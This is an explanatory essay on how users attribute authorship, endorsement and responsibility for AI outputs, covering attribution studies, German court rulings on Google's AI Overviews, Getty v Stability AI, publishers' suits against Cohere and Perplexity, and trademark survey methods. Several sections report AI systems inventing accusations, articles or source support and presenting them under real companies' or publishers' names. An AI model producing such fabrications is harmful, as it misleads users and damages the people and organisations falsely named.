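# Measuring how users attribute responsibility and endorsement for AI model outputs

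## What does it mean to attribute an AI output to someone?

Attribution is a person's belief that a particular party wrote, backs or must answer for a piece of content. AI makes attribution harder because several parties usually contribute to what a reader sees. One company trains the model, which is the software that generates the text or image. Another business builds the model into a website or app, and someone types a request. The reply may also cite a newspaper or public agency as its source. The screen often shows only one logo or none, so readers have to infer which parties were involved.

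Users' conclusions about who is behind an AI output affect whether they rely on it and where they complain when it turns out to be wrong. Courts have also considered the question, for instance in the German rulings on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Trademark litigants have long dealt with a similar problem. They survey shoppers about who makes or approved a product, then argue over whether the survey measured anything real. Before writing such a survey about AI, a researcher has to decide which belief to ask about, because the everyday question "who is behind this?" covers several.

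### A wrong answer from a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop that sells household appliances has a chatbot on its website, which runs on another company's model. A customer asks whether a certain electric heater is safe to use in a bathroom. The chatbot answers yes and links to a newspaper's review of heaters. The answer is wrong, and nothing in the review supports it. The customer buys the heater and uses it in a steamy bathroom, where the damp ruins it within a week.

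She might name any of several parties as the one behind that answer. The first is the model itself, which most people would call "the AI" or "the bot". The developer is the company that built the model, and she may never have heard of it. The deployer is the business that offers the model to users in its own product, here the shop. The cited source is the newspaper. The prompting user is whoever typed the request. In the shop, that is the customer herself, but someone who reads a generated post on social media is usually seeing the result of a stranger's prompt, and who that stranger is may matter a good deal. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) suggests that people might judge a generated health message differently if they thought an expert body such as the US Centers for Disease Control had initiated it, rather than an ordinary user or a foreign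 agent.

She might also say "nobody", meaning that software produced the words and no one stands behind them. That is a definite opinion, unlike "I don't know", so a questionnaire needs a separate option for each.

Users may not distinguish between an AI model's developer and its deployer, even though the distinction is clear in principle. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft had added to its web browser. Many of the participants had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the university ran on Microsoft software, yet none of them said anything to suggest that their relationship with one company differed from their relationship with the other. The group was small, and participants might have drawn the distinction if asked directly,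 but their silence suggests that a survey shouldn't assume users make it.

### Four judgments

People who attribute an output to someone may be making any of four judgments. The table lists each judgment, a question that would elicit it, and the answer our customer might give. Responsibility takes up three rows because the word can mean three things.

| Judgment | What the person believes | A plain question | The customer's answer |
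|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who or what composed the output | "Who or what do you think wrote this answer?" | The model |
| Authority | The output comes from a party with the knowledge or the office to settle the matter | "Does this answer come from anyone in a position to know? If so, who?" | The newspaper |
| Endorsement | A party approves of the output or shares the view it expresses | "Does any person or company approve of this answer? If so, who?" | The shop |
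| Responsibility: cause | Who or what brought about the effects | "Who or what caused the heater to fail?" | Herself |
| Responsibility: blame or credit | Who deserves blame or credit for the effects | "Does anyone deserve blame for what happened? If so, who?" | The developer |
| Responsibility: putting things right | Who must repair the harm | "Should anyone have to refund the heater? If so, who?" | The shop |

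Her answers name five parties and don't contradict one another. She thinks a machine composed the sentence. She believed it because she thought the facts came from a newspaper that tests heaters. She assumes the shop is happy with an answer that sells its stock. She switched the heater on in the steam herself, but she blames the company that sold a model prone to inventing support for its claims. She wants a refund from the shop because it has her money.

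Even with authorship, the plainest of the four, one party may supply the idea and another the wording. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 software students who had built whole applications with AI coding agents, programs that write and change code with little supervision. The students credited themselves with half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. If the researchers had asked only "who made this?", they could not have known whether the answers referred to the ideas or the code.

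Authorship also comes in degrees. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on students who were asked who deserved authorship of code they had submitted, with several levels of credit to choose from. Of 29 who had worked with ChatGPT, two claimed sole authorship, 16 would acknowledge ChatGPT or list it as a secondary author, and 11 would name it as co-author or primary author. A yes-or-no question would have forced the 16 in the middle to choose a side. People don't treat every tool that helps them as an author. Among 26 students who worked without AI and answered the same question about Google, 13 claimed sole authorship and none ranked Google above secondary author.

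Who has authority depends on what the customer asked. A question about a heater's safety calls for someone who knows about heaters. But the shop sets its own returns policy, so it has the authority to say whether she can return the heater after opening the box, whatever it knows about heaters. A chatbot's answer about returns can therefore seem authoritative simply because it appears on the shop's page, even to someone who wouldn't trust the same chatbot about electricity.

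Someone can endorse an answer without having written it or being an authority on its subject. A customer can think the shop approves of what its chatbot tells people, even though the shop didn't write the answer and may know nothing about bathrooms. Or she can think the shop has never seen the answer and has no view on it.

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) uses an invented case to separate the parts of responsibility. A model inserts a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. A developer skims the change and approves it, the program crashes, and a student cannot enrol. Who produced the faulty expression, who should have caught it, and who must restore the service are separate questions that can have different answers. Camargo objects to saying "we co-created it" because the phrase leaves all three unanswered.

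### What happened and what ought to happen

Whether a shop checked an answer before showing it is a factual question, while whether the shop should be held accountable for the answer is a normative one. Survey questions constantly mix the two, often by using the word "responsible", which can mean "did it" or "should be held accountable for it".

We can't infer whom a user holds responsible for an output from whom they think endorsed it, or the reverse. One customer thinks that the shop's staff approved the chatbot's replies, and that the shop should pay because it vouched for them. Another thinks the shop should pay because the staff checked nothing. A third agrees that nobody checked, but thinks that anyone who trusts a chatbot on electrical safety is solely responsible for the result. If the shop posts a notice that no human reviews the chatbot's replies, the first customer may stop believing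 that staff approved them and still want the refund.

In the table, authorship, authority, endorsement and cause are mostly matters of fact. Blame and the duty to put things right are norms, so a poll that asks the public whom to blame for AI errors collects opinions about norms. A question about the duty to put things right, such as "Who has to refund the heater?", may draw a guess about the law, a prediction of what the shop will do, or an opinion about what would be fair. The terms of a contract may differ from all three. Treude (2026), who compared the terms of service of widely used AI coding tools, points out that in practice these documents define who is accountable for the code. They are evidence of what the parties agreed to on paper, but only a user who clicked "accept" can report what that user believes.

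The distinction also matters because researchers can sometimes check a factual belief against a record. Pinto and colleagues could do this because the students had to label every saved change to their code with the agent that produced it. What the students reported having written showed no association with those labels. The students also supplied the labels, and some may have been incomplete, so the record is imperfect. The comparison still makes sense for a factual belief, but researchers couldn't use a log file to show that a customer is mistaken about who ought to pay.

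### Why "who is behind this?" has no readable answer

Suppose the shop surveys 100 customers with only that question, and 60 say "the shop". The shop then adds an AI label, a notice that AI wrote the reply, and repeats the survey with the same customers. Again 60 say "the shop". The label may still have changed their beliefs about who wrote the reply. For example, 30 of the 60 may have believed at first that an employee typed it and now believe that a machine did, but still say "the shop" because they would go there for a refund. A drop from 60 to 40 would be just as easy to misread, because it could mean that fewer customers think the shop wrote the reply or that fewer think it should pay, and the difference would matter a great deal to a manager or a judge.

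In practice, these judgments can vary separately, at least when people judge their own work. Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026), in *Whose Code Is It?*, studied 30 participants who programmed with AI help. According to Camargo, the more the AI contributed, the less participants felt the code was theirs and the more they attributed it to the AI, but their willingness to be accountable for systems in production stayed comparatively stable.

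Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, found a tighter link between ownership and responsibility: generative AI weakened people's feeling of ownership, which statistically accounted for all of its negative effect on how responsible they felt. The two findings differ but may not conflict, because agreeing to answer for a live system is close to accepting a duty, while feeling responsible for a piece of work is closer to feeling that one caused it. A researcher who finds that an AI label changes beliefs about authorship can't assume that beliefs about responsibility have also changed, or that they haven't, so each needs its own question. Both studies also concern people judging themselves, whereas a customer judging a shop's chatbot has no role of her own to defend beyond having typed the question.

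People may also assign the same responsibility to more than one party. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) reports a survey of the assistant's users inside a large company. It found that 89.2% felt they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% felt the assistant had one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 85% must have said yes to both. If the survey had allowed only one answer, they would have had to choose, and the results would have looked like a disagreement among users about who is responsible. It is also unclear what people mean when they say that software has a responsibility. Some may mean that its developer should have built it to filter out copyrighted material, in which case they are holding the developer responsible.

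### The machine or its programmer

Researchers in human-computer interaction asked a similar question decades ago. They use the term "source orientation" for who or what a person feels they are dealing with while using a machine. Experiments in the 1990s showed that people treat computers in ways they normally reserve for other people, such as being polite and returning favours. One explanation was that users respond to the computer as a social actor in its own right. The rival explanation was that users treat the computer as a medium, much like a telephone, and direct their politeness at an unseen programmer.

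Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the two explanations against each other. In their first study, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with computers and the other that they were dealing, through the machine, with the software's programmers. The groups responded differently, and they did so again in a second study that replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person elsewhere. This is the standard early test, but it may not be the first, because the bibliography of *Computers are social actors* lists a 1993 conference paper on whether computers are communicators, programmers or independent actors.

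Johnson and Gardner (2007) argue in *The Media Equation and team formation* that if people treated the computer as a stand-in for its programmer, telling them "this is the programmer" would add nothing, and the two groups should have behaved alike. They also report that in related experiments, most participants said they had no programmer in mind. Where a study used several computers, participants behaved differently towards each one, even though they assumed that one person had written all the programs.

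The inference is reasonable and counts against the idea that users take "computer" to mean "programmer". It doesn't cover the developer as a company, the deployer or a cited source, because none of these was among the labels. It also doesn't show what people believe. Johnson and Gardner favour the explanation that social responses to computers are mindless reactions to cues such as words and turn-taking, and may not match what the person would say on reflection. Someone can thank a chatbot while knowing that a company runs it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, likewise argues that current systems encourage people to experience an output as if an agent had produced it, whether or not anyone thinks the system is conscious.

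People's behaviour can differ from their questionnaire answers. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave 40 students a mock job interview with a recorded voice, filtered so that it could pass for a person or a machine. Students who believed the interviewer was human smiled during about 13% of the questions and filled silences during 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for those who believed it was a computer. The two groups' ratings of the interviewer hardly differed. Aharoni and Fridlund warn that their statistical power was low, so they may have missed a real difference in ratings, but a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have missed the effect of the human or computer label.

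Later work has mostly dropped the idea that users face one fixed source. Solomon and Wash (2014), in *Human-What Interaction?*, list what a person deals with online at any moment: hardware, browser, servers, engineers, companies, other users, and advertisers. They argue that nobody can attend to all of these at once, so people orient themselves to a few at a time. Designers can influence which ones people orient to. *Should Siri be a Source or Medium for Ads?* (2022) gave 264 people scenarios in which Apple's voice assistant either delivered an advertisement itself or relayed one from a human spokesperson. When Siri was the source, people who used such assistants mainly for information felt less in control and resented it, but people with social motives had a better experience.

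The Copilot users in Seymour and colleagues' study moved between sources in this way. When a reply was unsatisfactory, they frequently blamed their own prompts. When the interviewer asked why links to Microsoft's own pages had appeared, many reasoned that a company would naturally favour its own material. On matters of fact they trusted the citations, mostly without opening them. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, was reassured to see a link connected to a National Health Service trust. The page was about talking to people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought the answer was probably correct because it sounded logical, but began to doubt it.

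## Which legal disputes turn on whom users take to be speaking?

Judges already decide cases about AI by what an ordinary user would believe, often without evidence from users. In 2026 two German courts ruled on the same Google feature four days apart and disagreed about whom a user would take to be speaking. An English judge had to decide how people would understand a picture agency's watermark on an image the agency had never seen. In New York, publishers sued an AI company over articles they say its model invented and presented under their names. A survey of users could have helped with part of each dispute, but it couldn't have settled the parts that depended on the law or on how the software worked.

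### Two German courts on AI Overviews

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publishing house together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. Between them, two versions of the text accused the publisher and its subsidiary of luring customers into subscription traps, changing names to make themselves hard to identify, and ignoring written enquiries. The AI had confused them with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention either publisher. The publishers complained by letter, email and Google's online form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

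German courts have long held that the operator of a search engine that merely helps people find other people's pages has to act only once someone points out an obvious violation. The operator loses that protection if it has made the content its own, meaning it has visibly accepted responsibility for what the content says. Judges assess this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user who considers all the circumstances. LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, applied this test on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26 and held that Google's AI overviews were the company's own statements. It banned most of the accusations in them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

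The court pointed out that the overviews answered the query in their own words, arranged the material under headings found in none of the linked pages, and ended with advice. Most importantly, they contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms, and that it could have checked the text against the sources. The judges worried too that victims who could not sue Google would have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the accusations.

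Google argued that the links show users that an overview is based on other people's pages, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, because German law protects people from false headlines even though readers could turn to the full story inside. The overview made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. (An American court gave weight to such warnings in *Walters v OpenAI*, a defamation case.) The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated its overviews as unreliable.

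The court treated the text as Google's statement but didn't suppose that anyone at Google believed it. PPC Land, a news site for marketers, reports that the judges gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression partly because the main accusation came from an algorithm and so expressed nobody's conviction.

On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's request for an injunction against Google. People who searched Google for "Duftzwillinge", or scent twins, received lists of perfumes that imitate well-known brands, with links to the sellers. The lists appeared both in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a part of Google's search where users question an AI directly. The company said this infringed its trade marks. To win under EU trade mark law, it had to show that Google itself was using the brand names in its own commercial communication.

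The Berlin court relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2022 ruling in a dispute between the shoe designer Christian Louboutin and Amazon. Under that ruling, a marketplace can itself be using a brand name in someone else's listing if a normally informed and reasonably attentive user would connect the name with the marketplace's own services. Users are more likely to make this connection if the marketplace mixes outside listings with its own, puts its logo on all of them, and stores and ships the goods.

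The Berlin judges thought that Google users would make no such connection. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees the AI features as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write its own content. The judges reasoned that the links, snippets and preview images show that the AI is summarising other people's pages, so Google doesn't need to distance itself from the text. They would have reached the same conclusion even if the AI hadn't expressly referred to its sources. They also found it far-fetched that users would see a link between Google and the perfumes, because people expect a search engine to cover as much of the web as possible instead of favouring its business partners. They held this view even though advertisements for imitation perfumes appeared above some of the overviews.

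The Munich and Berlin decisions were both first-instance rulings on interim injunctions. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, says the Munich decision was not yet final, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. There is no known appeal in the Berlin case. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may consider the issue in a different case. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, notes that a higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that companies must answer for what their AI systems tell the public, but his list of rulings omits the Berlin decision.

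### What a survey could have told the German courts

The two rulings differ partly because the legal claims did. The Munich case involved invented accusations, while the Berlin case involved brand names in a summary that was apparently fairly accurate, as The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out. But both courts also asked whether users would see the text as Google's own. The German law firm SKW Schwarz thinks both decisions rest on the principle that a provider loses the protections of a neutral intermediary when people understand the output as the provider's own statement. The courts made conflicting assumptions about how users understand much the same display.

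Neither court cited a survey for its view of users. At issue was whether users believe that Google wrote the overview and endorses its content and, in the perfume case, whether they also believe that Google has a business connection with the products. A researcher could show one group of search users the overview and another an ordinary list of results, then ask both the same questions. If people named Google about as often for the list as for the overview, that would support Berlin's idea of a new format, while naming Google far more often for the overview would support Munich's view.

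Even a clear survey result might not have changed either outcome. The Munich judges held Google liable even supposing that users can check the links and know they should. In Berlin, the perfume company needed to show both that users would see the brand names as part of Google's own communication and that Google controlled their use. A survey in which nine out of ten users attributed the text to Google would have undermined the judges' view on the first point, but the company would still have lost because the judges also found that Google had no decisive influence over what the summaries contained.

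The reason that weighed most in Munich, that the accusation was invented, also had little to do with what users could see. An invented accusation looks the same on screen as an accurate summary, since both come with links. Users who don't open the links can't tell which one they are reading, so their beliefs about who is speaking can't depend on it. The fabrication was a good reason to hold Google liable, but it isn't evidence of who users thought was speaking.

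Who controls the system is a separate question from who seems to be speaking. The Munich judges said that only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin judges said that the content depended on which published information matched the user's query, and that Google played no part in choosing the sources. Google's engineers could tell a court more about this than users could, but the court would still have to decide how much influence legally counts as control. According to an article in The Decoder, the Berlin court got this wrong, because the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answers are structured and displayed. The article also asserts that most users treat the summaries as complete answers and never click through to the sources. Google's click records could test that claim better than a questionnaire could. The claim is consistent with the behavior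 of the small group of Copilot users described earlier, who trusted citations mostly without opening them.

A court can also hold a provider responsible without asking what users believe. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes an order of 24 September in which the regional court in Aachen applied the Munich court's reasoning to AI Mode. A doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital learned that AI Mode attributed another former professor's suspension and criminal conviction to him. He complained twice, and Google took no action either time. The court held Google responsible because it provides the AI search and because it knew about the complaint, and remarked that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. As Pfitzer tells it, the result didn't depend on whether a reader would think that Google was speaking,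 so a survey on that question would have added little.

A survey can measure the right belief and still leave the legal question open. The Munich publishers also wanted to stop Google from claiming that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way. According to PPC Land, the court refused because neither overview contained that statement. Readers might infer it, but a court can ban an implied claim only if the text makes the inference unavoidable. If a survey showed that 40% of readers draw the inference, a judge would still have to decide whether that makes it unavoidable.

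### The average consumer

In British and EU trade mark law, the ordinary user is called the "average consumer", someone reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. Judges do not treat this person as a statistical average. The English Court of Appeal explained the standard in a 2024 dispute between the supermarkets Lidl and Tesco, and the UK Supreme Court has since approved that explanation. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Mrs Justice Smith (2025) set out the standard at length before applying it to AI.

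The standard excludes people who are careless or ill-informed, as well as experts and people who take excessive care. It includes everyone else, whatever their age, gender, ethnicity or social group. How much attention they pay varies with the product, and they usually compare a brand name with an imperfect memory of it. A court can find infringement if a significant proportion of these people are likely to be confused, even if many others are not. As a matter of policy, the standard also balances the interests of trade mark owners, their competitors and consumers.

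One aim of the standard is to let courts decide as many cases as possible without evidence about consumers. For ordinary goods and services, judges may rely on their common sense and experience of the world. This works reasonably well for a product the judge has bought, but it is riskier for a new kind of software, which the judge may know much more or much less about than the typical user.

The legal weight of a survey percentage depends on the type of case and on which respondents are counted. Suppose a quarter of the people who see a logo on a generated image think the logo's owner approved the image, and the rest think the logo is a glitch. In an English trade mark case, that quarter might be enough. In an English defamation case, the court normally settles on a single meaning for the words, so a minority reading might not count at all. The researcher also has to decide whether to exclude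 careless respondents, and the law gives no exact test for identifying them.

### A picture agency's watermark on generated images

Getty Images licenses photographs. Its websites display each one with a grey translucent banner that carries the name Getty Images or iStock, and customers get a copy without it only when they buy a licence. Stability AI is the company behind Stable Diffusion, a model trained on huge numbers of pictures from the web to generate images from written requests. Some of the images it generated carried a version of Getty's banner, although Getty had never seen them.

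By the end of the trial in 2025, Getty had dropped much of its case. It dropped its claim about the model's training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim that certain outputs copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, and it dropped a related claim about its database rights. The judge still had to rule on the watermarks and on a copyright argument about the model itself.

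The judge first asked whether the watermarks had appeared for real users in the UK. The claim failed on this question for two later versions of Stable Diffusion, SD XL and v1.6. Getty estimated that 12.59 billion images had been generated with all variants of the model by August 2023, but after searching Discord, Twitter and Reddit, it couldn't produce one real example from either later version. The judge thought most of the examples Getty had generated for the case were contrived. Stability held more than 243 million images made by users of its website, but Getty chose not to ask for them after Stability's lawyers objected to the cost and effort. A sample of those images might have supplied the missing evidence, which asking users what they believed could not have done.

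For the earlier versions, the judge had to identify the average consumer. Both sides agreed that there were at least three kinds of consumer, depending on how they reached the model. Some download it and run it on their own computers, which takes technical skill. Others use code to send requests to Stability's computers through its Developer Platform, which takes good knowledge, but less than the first group needs. The third kind uses DreamStudio, a website where anyone with an account can type a request.

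She found that many people in the first two groups would understand that the watermarks came from the pictures used in training. A significant proportion of DreamStudio users wouldn't know how the model had been trained or why it might produce a watermark. All three groups would pay at least moderate attention to the images, since they had asked for them.

This difference in knowledge affects what people infer from a watermark. Picture agencies put their names on pictures they supply, so someone who doesn't know that a model can reproduce patterns from its training data might reasonably conclude that the image came from Getty, or that Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability. A licence would have seemed plausible because Getty launched its own image generator, trained on licensed pictures, in 2023. Someone who knows how these models work may see the watermark as a leftover from training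 but could still assume that Stability had paid for the photographs.

The judge accepted that some of the clearer watermarks could suggest such a link, and she upheld the trade mark claim for a small number of images from early versions of the model. She rejected Getty's claim that the watermarks had harmed the reputation of its marks. She dismissed the remaining copyright claim because the model doesn't store copies of the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point, which doesn't depend on what users believe.

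The belief at issue was mainly about endorsement, meaning a licence or some other approval from Getty, and to a lesser extent about authorship. The judge had no survey and relied on witnesses, Reddit posts and inference to decide what users understood. The posts came from a handful of people on a forum devoted to these models, and most of them understood that the watermarks came from the training data. The posts are reasonable evidence about knowledgeable users but weak evidence about someone who has just opened a DreamStudio account. A survey asking DreamStudio users what the watermark meant to them could have shown how many thought of a licence, how many thought of a fault, and how many thought nothing of it.

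Such a survey would have needed more than one image because the model produces a different picture each time. The watermarks ranged from near-perfect copies to what the judge called a "splodge", and people may draw a different conclusion from a legible "Getty Images" than from a grey smear. Testing only the sharpest example would exaggerate the effect, so the sample should reflect what users typically get.

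The researcher would also have needed two legal decisions in advance. The first was whether to consider only what is on the screen when the image appears, as Getty wanted, or also what the user had already seen on the way there, such as DreamStudio's terms of service. That decision would determine whether respondents should see the image alone or the whole route to it. The second was whose beliefs to consider. Getty wanted to include people with little technical knowledge who see an image because a friend or colleague shows it to them. The judge refused, because users dislike watermarks and would normally discard images that have them, and the few who had shared such images online were mostly pointing out an oddity. A survey of the general public would therefore have included many people whose beliefs the court had no reason to consider.

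Stability also argued that its more technical users would believe it had no control over the images. The judge rejected this, partly because users on Reddit were plainly struggling to remove the watermarks themselves. A survey could measure what users believe about Stability's control, but those beliefs could be wrong, since its actual control depends on how it built, trained and ran the model.

### Invented articles under real newspapers' names

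The German cases were about whether Google was speaking, whereas the publishers in *Advance Local Media v Cohere* fear that users will mistake them for the speaker. Fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, Forbes and the Los Angeles Times, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models called Command and sells access to them. Command can look up outside documents before it answers. The publishers say that when this feature is off and a user asks for a particular article, Command often makes up the entire text and presents it under a real publisher's trade marks.

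Cohere asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, including both trade mark claims. Judge McMahon (2025) refused on 13 November in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. At this stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible. The plaintiffs must show reason to expect that supporting evidence will emerge later, when each side has to hand over relevant material, but not that they will probably win.

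The ruling therefore lets the publishers' claims go ahead. It doesn't establish that Command invents articles as often as the publishers say, that ordinary users see the invented articles, or that anyone has believed one. A survey would have been premature because the judge wasn't weighing evidence about users.

A survey could be very useful later in such a case. The main question is whether someone who asks for a Guardian article, and receives a text with the Guardian's name on it, thinks the Guardian wrote it. Users who know that chatbots make things up might suspect that this one has. The survey could also ask about endorsement, since some people might think that the AI wrote the text and that the publisher had approved the use of its name. The court would still have to decide whether Cohere's use of the names is lawful.

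The parties would contest the choice of material here too. On the copyright claims, Cohere objected that the examples came from the publishers' own investigators and didn't reflect how customers use Command. The judge accepted the examples for the time being, partly because outsiders can't see what other users receive. Getty's examples met a similar objection in London, where the judge at a full trial dismissed most of those from the later models. A survey built on prompts that no real customer would type could fail for the same reason, however well the researcher worded the questions. Records of real conversations would be safer material.

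Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster brought a similar claim against Perplexity, an AI search company, in September 2025. They object that Perplexity displays their names alongside text that its AI invented. Perplexity typically writes an answer and lists its sources, so a user could easily see that Perplexity wrote the answer and still believe that the facts came from Britannica. Researchers who surveyed users only about who wrote the answer would miss that mistake, because the user would answer correctly.

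## How do trademark surveys measure beliefs about source and approval?

In the United States, a company infringes a trademark if it uses a name, logo or design that is "likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive". The trademark's owner doesn't have to produce a customer who was actually confused. *Trademark Surveys* (Diamond and Franklyn, 2014) describes how parties to trademark cases once called hand-picked consumers to testify about their reactions to a brand. One judge complained in 1935 that he could hear a hundred such witnesses and still not know whether they were typical. Lawyers now commission surveys instead, in which a larger sample of people answer the same questions without knowing who is paying for the survey.

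Courts count mistaken beliefs about a product's sponsorship, approval or affiliation as confusion, along with mistaken beliefs about who made it. Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, gives an example in The Trademark Reporter (2023). A company ran Caribbean cruises for motorcyclists under the name Hogs on the High Seas, and many riders associate the word "hog" with Harley-Davidson's owners' club. A survey that Swann commissioned for Harley suggested that 27% of motorcycle riders thought Harley promoted or approved of the cruises. Riders could hold this belief about endorsement without thinking that Harley ran the cruises.

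"Source" means the company that puts a product on the market, even if another firm manufactures it. A question about source is therefore closer to "which business does this come from?" than to "who wrote this?" Affiliation is looser than approval, since someone can think two firms belong to the same group without thinking either has approved anything.

### Eveready: one product and an open question

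The most widely accepted way to measure these beliefs comes from *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Incorporated*, a 1976 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Union Carbide sold more than $100 million of Eveready batteries, flashlights and small bulbs a year. Ever-Ready Incorporated, a Chicago importer, sold reading lamps and tiny bulbs to fit them, marked "Ever-Ready". Union Carbide sued, and its market researcher ran one survey about the lamps and another about the bulbs.

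In the lamp survey, interviewers screened out anyone who worked in the lamp or bulb trade. They showed the remaining 1,009 people a picture of an Ever-Ready lamp and asked, "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?" They then asked, "What makes you think so?" and had each person "name any other products put out by the same concern" as the lamp. The interviewers never mentioned Union Carbide or batteries. In the bulb survey, interviewers showed 1,014 people a pack of bulbs, asked similar questions, and also asked whether they had seen the company's advertising.

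Only six people in the lamp survey named Union Carbide. Another 551 answered the last question with a product that Union Carbide sold, such as batteries or flashlights. The company counted them as confused too, for a total of 557 people, or 55%. Without the 551, the rate would have been 0.6%, so the case depended on whether those people counted as confused.

In *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Inc* (Northern District of Illinois, 1975), the trial judge gave both surveys little if any weight. In the bulb survey, about 600 people said that "Ever-Ready" made the bulbs because the pack said so, and he thought this proved only that they could read. Another 179 did not know who made the bulbs, but 48 of them answered "batteries" or "flashlights" when interviewers asked what else the company made. He thought that question had suggested those answers.

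The Seventh Circuit reversed his decision. Few shoppers know which corporation owns a famous brand, and the judges held that people only had to connect the lamp with "the single, though anonymous, source" of Eveready products. Someone who believes her lamp comes from the company that makes her batteries has made the relevant mistake, even if she has never heard of Union Carbide. But the court refused to count 57 people in the bulb survey who had only recalled advertising. Ever-Ready Incorporated hardly advertised its bulbs, so any advertisement they remembered was probably Union Carbide's.

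The counting rule makes sense, but it relies on the inference that a person who says "batteries" believes the battery company made the lamp. She may instead have read "Ever-Ready" off the lamp and, when asked to name another product, said the first thing the word brought to mind. Removing the 48 doubtful answers would lower the share of bulb respondents who named Union Carbide's products from 54% to 49%, which is still high. But people who began by reading out the name may also have said "batteries" only because the word brought them to mind, and nobody can tell how many did. Swann thinks the number was substantial, although he also thinks Union Carbide would have won without any survey because the names were nearly identical and the brand was so famous.

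Courts now treat the lamp survey as the standard version. Interviewers usually ask who "makes or puts out" the product, and often add questions about authorisation, approval or association. They can leave out the question about other products if the two companies sell similar ones. Researchers disagree about whether to take the product away before asking the questions. Swann would leave an expensive lamp in view because a buyer would examine it. He might remove a cheap pack of bulbs, since a shopper would only glance at it.

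The format suits brands that people can recall without help, because respondents see only the newer product and have to supply the older brand from memory. Specialists used to reserve it for the first brand that comes to mind in a category, but that now looks too strict. In tests by the survey researcher Hal Poret, only 3% of people could name Kix cereal unprompted, yet 25% connected it with an invented snack bar called Kixx. A low score is harder to interpret for an obscure brand, because respondents may see no connection with the newer product or may not have thought of the older one.

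### Squirt: two products and a choice of answers

The main alternative is to show or describe both products and ask whether they are connected. This method comes from *SquirtCo v. Seven-Up Company* (1980), a case in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. SquirtCo had sold a grapefruit drink called Squirt since the 1930s, and in 1978 Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst. Seven-Up said the name came from "quench thirst", but SquirtCo said it was an anagram of Squirt.

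SquirtCo commissioned surveys in two cities, describing them to respondents as a study of grocery products. In Chicago, where Quirst wasn't yet on sale, interviewers stopped women aged 25 and over as they left department stores. They played each woman four radio advertisements, for Squirt, Quirst, a disinfectant and a brand of cheese. Then they asked whether she thought the two drinks "are put out by the same company or by different companies", and what made her think that. In Phoenix, where shops had stocked Quirst for about six weeks, interviewers asked the same questions of women who had bought soft drinks that day, but didn't play the advertisements.

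| Answer | Chicago (152 people) | Phoenix (476 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 51 (34%) | 110 (23%) |
| Different companies | 84 (55%) | 161 (34%) |
| Don't know | 17 (11%) | 205 (43%) |

Far more people in Phoenix than in Chicago said they didn't know, perhaps because the Phoenix respondents hadn't just heard advertisements for both drinks. This lowered the share of "same company" answers in Phoenix. Among people who gave an opinion, 38% in Chicago and 41% in Phoenix said "same company". The table therefore doesn't support Seven-Up's argument that the lower figure in Phoenix showed shoppers were learning to tell the brands apart.

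Seven-Up had better objections. It said a question with two alternatives encourages guessing, since "I don't know" seems like the wrong answer. It also pointed out that the same Phoenix bottler handled both drinks, so a woman who said one company "put out" both might have been right. And the interviewers had relied entirely on sound, although shoppers choose soft drinks mostly by sight.

The trial judge also recoded the Phoenix answers. Based on the reasons people gave, he decided that only 61 of the 110 who said "same company" had shown confusion. He then added 53 people who had said "different companies" but whose reasons he thought showed confusion, for a total of 114, or 24%, which the court rounded to 25%. This total was close to the original 110, but the two groups had only 61 people in common. The rate would have been 13% if he had required both a "same company" answer and a confused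 reason, and 34% if he had accepted either. A researcher who picks the coding rule after seeing the answers can therefore largely determine the result.

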